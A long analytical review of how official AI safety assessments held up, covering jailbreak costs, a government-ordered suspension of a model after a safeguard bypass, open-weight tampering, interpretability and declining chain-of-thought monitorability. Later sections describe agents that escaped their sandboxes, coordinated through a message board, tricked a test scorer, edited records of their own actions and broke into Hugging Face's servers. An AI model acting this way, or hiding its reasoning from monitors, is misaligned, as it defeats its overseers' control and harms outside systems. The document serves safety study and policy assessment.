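They attributed the improvement to extra layers of protection, including new kinds of refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks. How well a model was protected depended most on how much effort the company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

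In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the seven-hour figure harder to interpret, because if software can search for jailbreaks, an expert's time is no longer a good measure of the effort required. Testers would also have to report how much computing the attack used and how many requests it sent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats two conclusions from 2025, that experts and algorithms can consistently defeat safeguards and that developers have greatly increased the effort required. It cites AISI's 2025 work for the increase, so its agreement on that point is not independent confirmation.

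### What the extra hours change

Whether seven hours is a long time depends on who is attacking. A casual user might spend half an hour trying something from an internet forum. That could have been enough for the earlier system, whose weakness was public, but the later system had no public jailbreak to copy. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. Casual users are therefore mostly shut out until somebody publishes a working jailbreak, after which the danger lasts until the developer fixes the weakness.

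A skilled individual can spare seven hours, but has to spend them sending suspicious requests to a company that may be watching. Suppose the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the attacker each hour. The chance of detection is then less than 1 per cent over ten minutes and about 30 per cent over seven hours (1 − 0.95⁷). The longer attack is therefore riskier as well as slower, provided the company monitors its users and closes attackers' accounts when it finds them.

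For a well-funded group, the change is small. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak has risen from about $33 to $1,400. Another 40-fold increase would raise the time required to 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and the cost to $56,000. This might delay a well-funded group but would be unlikely to stop it.

A group that gets past the safeguards has only obtained answers. AISI cautions that its measure does not capture whether a novice could use the information. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a safeguard that fails against a funded group may still limit how many people reach that stage.

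### Prompt injection

The 50% success rate within ten attempts comes from a different kind of test, and nobody can convert it into hours. The developers' figures that Bengio and colleagues used in the second update cover models released up to July 2025, so they cannot show whether 2026 models resist prompt injection better.

A lower attack success rate in a later system card would also not show how much the safeguards had improved. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed against an old model. The developer trains a new model on those attacks, and only 10 of them still work, so the reported rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If outsiders then write 100 new attacks, of which 50 work on the old model and 45 on the new one, the improvement against an adapting opponent is only five percentage points. To measure that improvement, testers need to try new attacks on both models.

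### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak as a reason to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

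The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day the order arrived, disputed that the bypass justified a recall, calling it narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The company said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer at present, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of advanced models.

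After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, including some from competitors, so others can check it.

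If Anthropic is right, the episode is an example of the marginal risk that Kapoor wants assessors to consider, because the safeguard failed but the attackers gained nothing they could not have got elsewhere. The company has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. AISI's times relate mainly to how easy jailbreaks are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on added ability.

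Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objected that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing against undiscovered ones. This is correct, since the 99 per cent figure measures performance against a known attack, not against an opponent who adapts. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

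The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, to miss fewer dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If a stricter filter catches 50 more of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks an extra 1 per cent of the rest, it stops about 100,000 more innocent requests, or 2,000 for each additional harmful one. The 2026 report's summary of content filters does not list false alarms as a drawback, although they were a major one for Fable 5.

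The episode fits the assessments' general picture that safeguards are stronger but people can still sometimes defeat them. That picture is little help to an official who has to act. The government restricted a model over a bypass that its developer considered trivial, and the assessments did not specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

### Open-weight models

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards because the model ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. AISI reported that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and disable its filters, and that even exploratory academic work had made limited progress on defending such models. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

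Not every closed model is well protected. AISI found that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on less well-defended closed ones, but developers can improve a closed model's protection later.

Researchers have tried to build protections that a hostile owner of a model cannot remove. One method is unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues reported that other researchers had undone it with very little further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, since a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also leave the model without some useful abilities.

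This approach is still close to the research stage, and the evidence for it is thin. The second update cites a single study, by a team that included Casper and Davies, to support the method's advantage. AISI described the evidence as early, and its researchers thought it unclear how precise and effective the method would be in practice.

OpenAI tried another approach when it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it retrained the models for harmful purposes and reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such a test can justify releasing a model without relying on its refusals, but it will be harder to pass as open-weight models become more capable.

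Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. At that lag, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would delay access to a dangerous ability by only four to eight months. The delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an attack. Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese series of open-weight models, was among the models that reproduced the Fable 5 results, so for that particular task the delay had already ended.

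### Verdicts

The table judges each quoted statement by the models and evidence of its own date.

| Date | Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Attackers succeed "with low to moderate effort" | Held up | AISI later defeated a leading system from 2024–25 in ten minutes |
| May 2024 | Filters are "generally imperfect" extra layers | Held up | They help, but testers keep getting past them |
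| January 2025 | No method reliably prevents overtly unsafe outputs | Held up | AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested |
| November 2025 | Resistance improved, but attackers succeed about half the time in ten attempts | Held up | Developers' figures and AISI's tests both show partial progress |
| November 2025 | Layers can prevent harm "even if one layer fails" | Held up | The claim is modest, and systems with added layers took longer to defeat |
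| November 2025 | Getting round safeguards is becoming relatively cheaper | Too vague to judge | It does not specify the safeguard, and nobody has compared the costs |
| November 2025 | Techniques for open-weight models "remain immature" | Held up | Users can still remove most protections cheaply |
| February 2026 | Adversarial training is "an effective method" | Too vague to judge | "Effective" could describe almost any improvement |
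| February 2026 | Filters are "a very effective way" to reduce misuse | Too favourable | Strong protection existed only for some systems and some kinds of request |

The conclusion about the relative cost of attack and defence could change. Bengio and colleagues based the claim partly on research into tampering with training data, which is a different threat from a user seeking forbidden answers. AISI's results suggest that attacks on the best-defended systems became more expensive, but defence did too. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. Settling the question would require measuring spending on both attack and defence.

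The verdict on filters is the most debatable. "Vulnerable to some attacks" is a mild description of products that AISI's experts had defeated every time, and only three months earlier the second update had noted that evidence on how safeguards perform in real use was lacking. Bengio and colleagues did mention attacks, and their sentence may well be true of accidental harm and casual users. Anyone who suspects that drafting or company influence made the assessments too favourable can point to this sentence, although the work it cites for the filters' effectiveness is not marked as company research.

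For closed models, the results fit Casper's view best. As he would expect, the later of AISI's two systems was hard but not impossible to defeat, although other closed systems were defeated within minutes. The difference came mainly from how much effort companies had made, which also supports his and Dobbe's emphasis on institutions. An official assessing a closed model's safety should ask how much effort its developer has put into protecting it, and against which kinds of misuse.

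The evidence on open-weight models does not support a complaint that the assessments were too pessimistic. Casper was pessimistic about these models too, and the tests support his view. Kapoor's argument about marginal risk still applies, because a new open-weight model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each looks acceptable compared with the last.

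## Later evidence on looking inside models and reading their reasoning

Testers can judge a filter by attacking it until it fails. Researchers use interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring to find out what a model is doing, so they can check the results only if they already know the answer. The official assessments were pessimistic about interpretability from the start. Chain-of-thought monitoring was barely under way when the series of assessments began. OpenAI now treats it as a core part of its safety strategy, but evidence from late 2026 indicates that the method is getting weaker.

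### Finding patterns and testing causes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through its layers. Interpretability researchers record the activations while the model reads or writes, then look for patterns in them.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers might collect 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, record the model's activations x for each, and choose weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. The probe can then score new requests. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so it can detect only what researchers thought to label.

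A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained without labels, that turns each list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then reconstructs x from f as closely as it can. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the λ term penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then read the texts that make one entry (a "feature") large and try to name what those texts have in common. In the 2025 report, Bengio and his colleagues mentioned features for particular people and places, for errors in code and for descriptions of how to make drugs.

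A pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers test this by adding or removing the pattern while the model is running and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If a feature labelled "deception" is active whenever a model lies, but the model lies just as often when the feature is removed, the feature is not the cause. Attackers can also use knowledge of a model's internals. The 2025 report cites a study which found that models represent refusing harmful requests in a simple way, which makes the refusals easy to exploit. Bengio and his colleagues thought that further progress might favour the defenders of closed models, since attackers cannot see those models' internals.

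### What the assessments said about interpretability

In the interim report's summary, Bengio and his colleagues described techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output as "severely limited". In the chapter on assessing models, they wrote that interpretability "has sometimes improved practical diagnostics and understanding", but that experts still debated how much it could help with rigorous assessments. They were harsher in the chapter on reducing risk, writing that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's actual computations, "has not yet been useful and competitive" with other ways of analysing models for practical purposes.

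The summary left out the practical gains, so an official who read only that page would not have learned that researchers had sometimes used interpretations of a model to find vulnerabilities.

In the key findings of January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that the techniques "remain severely limited" but that researchers were "making some progress". In the chapter on training, they wrote that it was "still unclear" whether interpretability would become useful enough to inform how developers train and test models. The most hopeful passage is about work that the key findings do not mention, in which an automated agent uses interpretability tools to review a model. A preliminary study had shown this on a small scale, and Bengio and his colleagues saw "no clear barrier to scaling up this kind of work".

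The second update has a similar mismatch. In its summary of technical methods, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that monitoring, which can cover a model's internal computations as well as its outputs, could prevent "some undesired behaviours" but had "substantial limitations". In a later heading, they wrote that monitoring tools can detect and prevent "many potentially harmful behaviours". In all three documents, the summary was more cautious than parts of the text it summarised. A reader would expect the opposite if drafting had made the summaries reassuring.

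### Tests of interpretability

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which directly compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that had not appeared in the training examples. A detector based on a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds.

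The team then trained autoencoders specifically on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept the technique as one tool among several.

The comparison suited the probe because the team knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful when researchers don't.

Earlier the same month, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had set up a case of that kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of giving whatever answers would earn high scores from the programs that rate models during training, including answers that exploited flaws in those programs. The model had learned of 52 invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

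Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for interpretability in particular. The three successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the invented flaws, so the comparison does not show how much the internals helped and how much the data did. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. All the teams also knew that there was something to find, which a developer checking a new model does not.

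By 2026, developers were using these tools on commercial models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, Anthropic described looking inside the model to investigate odd behaviour, such as cases in which it misreported what a software tool had returned. This kind of diagnosis helps explain known faults but gives little indication of how many remain undetected.

Linear probes have advanced further. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes often failed on inputs much longer than their training examples. They designed probes that handled long inputs better, tested them against attackers who adapted, and reported that the work had informed the probes Google uses against misuse in its Gemini products.

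Since early 2025, researchers have made more progress in predicting behaviour from a model's internals than in explaining it. A probe can flag a request as a likely cyberattack without showing how the model would carry it out. That may be enough for a regulator who only wants to block such requests, but finding out whether a model has a hidden goal requires an explanation, and for that purpose "severely limited" remains a fair description.

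### Reading what a model writes

Chain-of-thought monitoring requires much less mathematics. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads a model's written reasoning, often along with its actions, and scores how suspicious they look. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, software blocks the action or sends it to a person for review. Testers measure how well this works by giving a model tasks in which they know it will sometimes misbehave, then counting how many cases of misbehavior the monitor catches and how many harmless cases it flags.

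Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning for anything complicated, because a monitor cannot read steps that the model never writes. The text must also reflect the computation that produces the answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

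In the interim report's section on monitoring, Bengio and his colleagues did not mention reading a model's reasoning, but they warned that models' explanations of their decisions tend to be misleading. That problem is related but different, because reasoning written before a decision can influence it, unlike a later explanation. The omission was reasonable in May 2024, since OpenAI did not release o1, its first model trained to write long reasoning before answering, until that September. In the executive summary of the 2025 report, they described chains of thought as a way to make models more capable.

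In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for monitoring models' reasoning as a safeguard. They called the method promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Bengio, who chaired the assessments, was a co-author, so he knew of the concern well before the 2026 report.

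In that report, Bengio and colleagues gave chain-of-thought monitors their own entry in the summary of safeguards. The entry included the warnings about unreliability and about training models to produce harmless-looking reasoning.

### From promise to decline

The evidence was fairly favourable when the 2026 report came out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage.

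Six months later, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The company had seen no evidence of steganography, in which a model hides messages in innocent-looking text. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. His remark suggests that he did not think interpretability, the obvious substitute, could yet replace it.

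Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They used two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. An increase in either should make monitoring harder.

They found that models with lower perplexity after initial training were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word or fragment before seeing it. A model that gives each correct word or fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of initial training, so a developer can make a model harder to monitor just by improving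 it.

Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. This seems to conflict with the company's finding in March that control fell with further training, but both may be right, since the November result was only that reinforcement learning can increase control. OpenAI called its two measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

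The UK AI Security Institute has measured the same trend from outside the companies. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) compared that expectation with tests of unreleased models and found many of the relevant properties weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

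UK AISI published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on the same day. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times describe how hard the problems are, not how long a plan for misbehaviour a model could form without writing it down.

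The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test does not measure how often they omit things in ordinary use. In simulations, recent models have also become better at getting past monitors that see only their actions.

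Some of the evidence is more encouraging. 凤凰网 relays the institute's view that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. OpenAI's agents have misbehaved during the company's own work, but their reasoning was transparent in those cases, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. Mills (2026) noted in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor.

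### Training that hides misbehaviour

Better models are one cause of the decline, and the way developers train them can be another. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it sometimes cheated, for example by making a program stop before the tests ran. They then penalised the model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning.

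The penalty prevented some of the cheating but not most of it. The model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

The 2026 report warned about this effect. The researchers noticed it because they also checked what the model did. A developer who relied only on the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

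### How the statements hold up

The last two statements in the table are paraphrases.

| Date | Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Explanation techniques are "severely limited" | Held up | Researchers still cannot reliably explain a given output |
| May 2024 | Interpretability has "sometimes improved" practical diagnostics | Held up | The claim is modest, and the writers cited examples |
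| May 2024 | Mechanistic interpretability is not yet "useful and competitive" | Held up | A simple probe beat sparse autoencoders ten months later |
| January 2025 | Techniques "remain severely limited", with "some progress" | Held up | The 2025 studies found both successes and failures |
| January 2025 | It is "still unclear" whether interpretability will inform training and testing | Held up | Developers' practical use of it was only beginning |
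| January 2025 | There is "no clear barrier to scaling up" automated review | Too vague to judge | Cost or poor accuracy might or might not count as a barrier |
| November 2025 | Monitoring prevents "some undesired behaviours" but has "substantial limitations" | Held up | Monitors caught real misbehaviour and missed some |
| November 2025 | Monitoring can prevent "many potentially harmful behaviours" | Too vague to judge | "Many" could be most of them or a small fraction |
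| February 2026 | Chain-of-thought monitors can be unreliable | Held up | Researchers already knew that some misbehaviour went unnoticed |
| February 2026 | Training for harmless-looking reasoning can teach misleading behaviour | Held up | OpenAI researchers had already produced the effect in an experiment |

A critic who thinks the assessments were too gloomy would most likely target their harshest statements about interpretability. Those statements were about explanation or mechanistic work, so the success of linear probes, which predict without explaining, does not refute them. A fairer complaint would be that the summaries gave interpretability as their example of a weak method and did not mention that simpler ways of using a model's internals looked promising.

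The assessment's statement that chain-of-thought monitors "can be unreliable" was true in February 2026, but it would be true of almost any monitor. It gave officials no indication that the method might soon get worse, although Bengio had signed a warning about that risk.

### When a method loses maturity

Chain-of-thought monitoring can become less mature, even if nobody changes the monitor, although people usually expect safety methods to progress only from the laboratory to real use.

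Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the misbehaviour that a model mentions in its reasoning and, by noticing suspicious actions, 20 per cent of the misbehaviour that the model does not mention. If the model mentions 90 per cent of its misbehaviour, the monitor catches 87.5 per cent overall (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the next model mentions only 60 per cent, the same monitor catches 65 per cent, about a quarter less than before.

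A filter becomes weaker when attackers learn to get round it, whereas written reasoning can become a less useful safeguard as a side effect of ordinary progress in AI. Interpretability has a milder version of this problem. Internal patterns differ between models, so researchers have to refit their probes and autoencoders for each new one, and accuracy measured on the old model may not carry over.

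This is awkward for an annual assessment. The 2026 report covers evidence from before December 2025, so if the next edition appears in February 2027, some officials will by then be relying on evidence 14 months old. Specialists have also found progress hard to forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites its authors' earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that by 2028 models might be able to solve, without written reasoning, problems that take people more than seven minutes. In September, the paper put GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tests had become too easy to give a precise figure.

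Publishing more often would help, and the short updates of 2025 were a start. Assessors could also state what a favourable judgement depends on. For example, they might write that chain-of-thought monitoring works well on models that cannot solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and give the latest measurement. An official could then check whether a new model still meets that condition without waiting for the next edition. Nobody has established how many minutes of unwritten reasoning is too many, so the condition would be a warning sign rather than a precise limit.

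Developers have the necessary measurements before anyone else. The 2025 position paper recommended that they evaluate and report monitorability, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers has them file this information with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). If assessors could use those filings, they could revise a judgement when a model came out.

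Assessors would also need to distinguish how widely companies use a method from how well it works. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring for misalignment to all external use in which the model operates tools, which required significant computing power. An assessor who measured only how much monitoring companies do would have recorded progress that month, even though OpenAI had just reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

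## Later evidence on alignment training, testing and loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI had no chain-of-thought monitors running on those tests, and it widened its monitoring partly because of this failure. The breach is the best-documented case so far of problems that the official assessments had discussed mostly in the abstract.

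### What the assessments said

Alignment training tries to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends. Bengio and his colleagues warned in the interim report about relying on human approval, and the UN panel pointed to the lack of guarantees that agents will follow instructions. Neither warning included an estimate of how often the training fails.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had "become harder to conduct". Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

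The writers were more careful about loss of control. The interim report's summary lists it among risks that could emerge, and describes their likelihood as "debated among researchers". The 2026 report judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In the UN agents brief, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, the panel wrote that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" exists. The interim report and the UN brief don't indicate the size of the disagreement, so an official cannot tell whether experts are evenly split or one in a hundred dissents.

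### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need on release. It therefore tested the models with fewer safeguards than its products have. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

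Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the sandboxes shared one service, which let agents install software packages. During training in May 2026, agents began using this service to leave notes for one another and then to reach the internet.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

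Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied, from inside OpenAI, what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

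Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some searched Hugging Face for records of other tests that might show how the scorer worked. They got in with login credentials exposed on the internet, then used previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of servers.

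OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the second check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early report in The Decoder, described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions, and OpenAI also names the search for answers as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. The difference is important for safety because an agent that interferes with the scorer undermines the evidence people use to judge it. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small, successful alterations. In every case they saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not a person.

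Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. According to Scientific American, the company said that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and that it had found no sign of changes to its public models. In its forensic analysis, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

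Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. An alert on 19 July about odd activity in OpenAI's network led to the discovery. By then, the agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he also said the incident proved that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. His company's business is sharing models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the fact that OpenAI was unaware of the problem for a week gives it some support.

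### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI's products have instructions, filters and automated reviewers that make misbehaviour less likely, but the company had not applied them to these tests. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

That is a large improvement, but it may not prevent a breach when a developer runs many agents. Suppose one agent in 20 tries to break into other systems when the protections are absent, and one in 2,000 tries when they are in place. Among 20,000 agents, the number that try falls from 1,000 to ten. Wijk and colleagues report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that one agent's request for help started the board that 1,200 eventually used. Ten agents might therefore be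 enough to cause a breach.

OpenAI also reported that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging evidence for monitoring, but the company had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well a monitor would have done in July. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and the on-call staff had not done so in June.

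OpenAI had most of the layers of protection that Bengio and his colleagues described in the second update, but did not use them where it ran its most dangerous tests. Dobbe's point that safety is a property of the whole system applies here, because even a perfect monitor would not have helped if the company had left it off.

The sandbox, by contrast, was running and OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the agents still found a way out. It failed at the level of the maturity ladder that requires a safeguard to withstand an opponent that adapts.

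OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### The UN panel's reading

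The UN agents brief appeared on 21 September, 26 days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their accounts. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI blamed neglected cybersecurity first, but was more worried that training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own" and knowingly break safety instructions.

OpenAI's data partly support the worry about training. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. As the run progressed, the model increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of its tools and exchanged messages with other agents without permission.

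Reinforcement learning can produce such a trend without anyone intending it. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 100 times, working honestly and failing in 98 attempts and passing in the other two by cheating. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in those two attempts, so it cheats more often in the next round. A developer can prevent this by catching the cheating or by rewarding the model for reporting that the task is impossible. OpenAI says it now does more of both.

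Whether the agents had "goals of their own" depends on what the phrase means. Some stopped their assigned tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, a goal that no person had given them. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted permission. But most of the activity can be traced to the aim of passing a test, and the investigation did not show that any agent had a lasting goal that it would carry into other work.

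The panel's statement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" goes further than this evidence supports. The panel had just left open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that plan around them, so it was too early to say that they are failing. Most of OpenAI's safeguards were not running during the incident, so it shows little about how well they work. The sandbox's failure does support the panel's statement, as does OpenAI's finding that same month that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

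The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version. In a June article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the research fellow Tony Oweke had written that the panel's thematic briefs generally receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, though he was not assessing the agents brief itself. The panel had less than a month to examine a complicated event, and it relied on disclosures by the two companies and on outside investigators who had spent six days at OpenAI.

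### The objections of Tucker, Dignum and Ericson

In October, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson criticised the brief for being built around this case and for treating the case as a problem of AI agents. They argued that the case may have been a familiar failure of secure design and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent.

Much of OpenAI's own account supports them. Staff had seen warning signs in May and June, and the company tested its models' hacking skills without the monitors it used elsewhere. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought that better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. But there is good reason to study agents in particular, because ordinary software in a badly secured sandbox does not look for a way out, recruit hundreds of other programs and share stolen credentials with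 them.

Their second objection is to the framing. "Technically, the system didn't fail at all," they write. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result because developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few norms. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, listing impossible tasks and rewards for cheating among the causes. Many researchers would call the outcome misalignment, because the model learned to pursue something its developer did not want, so the dispute is partly about what to call the failure.

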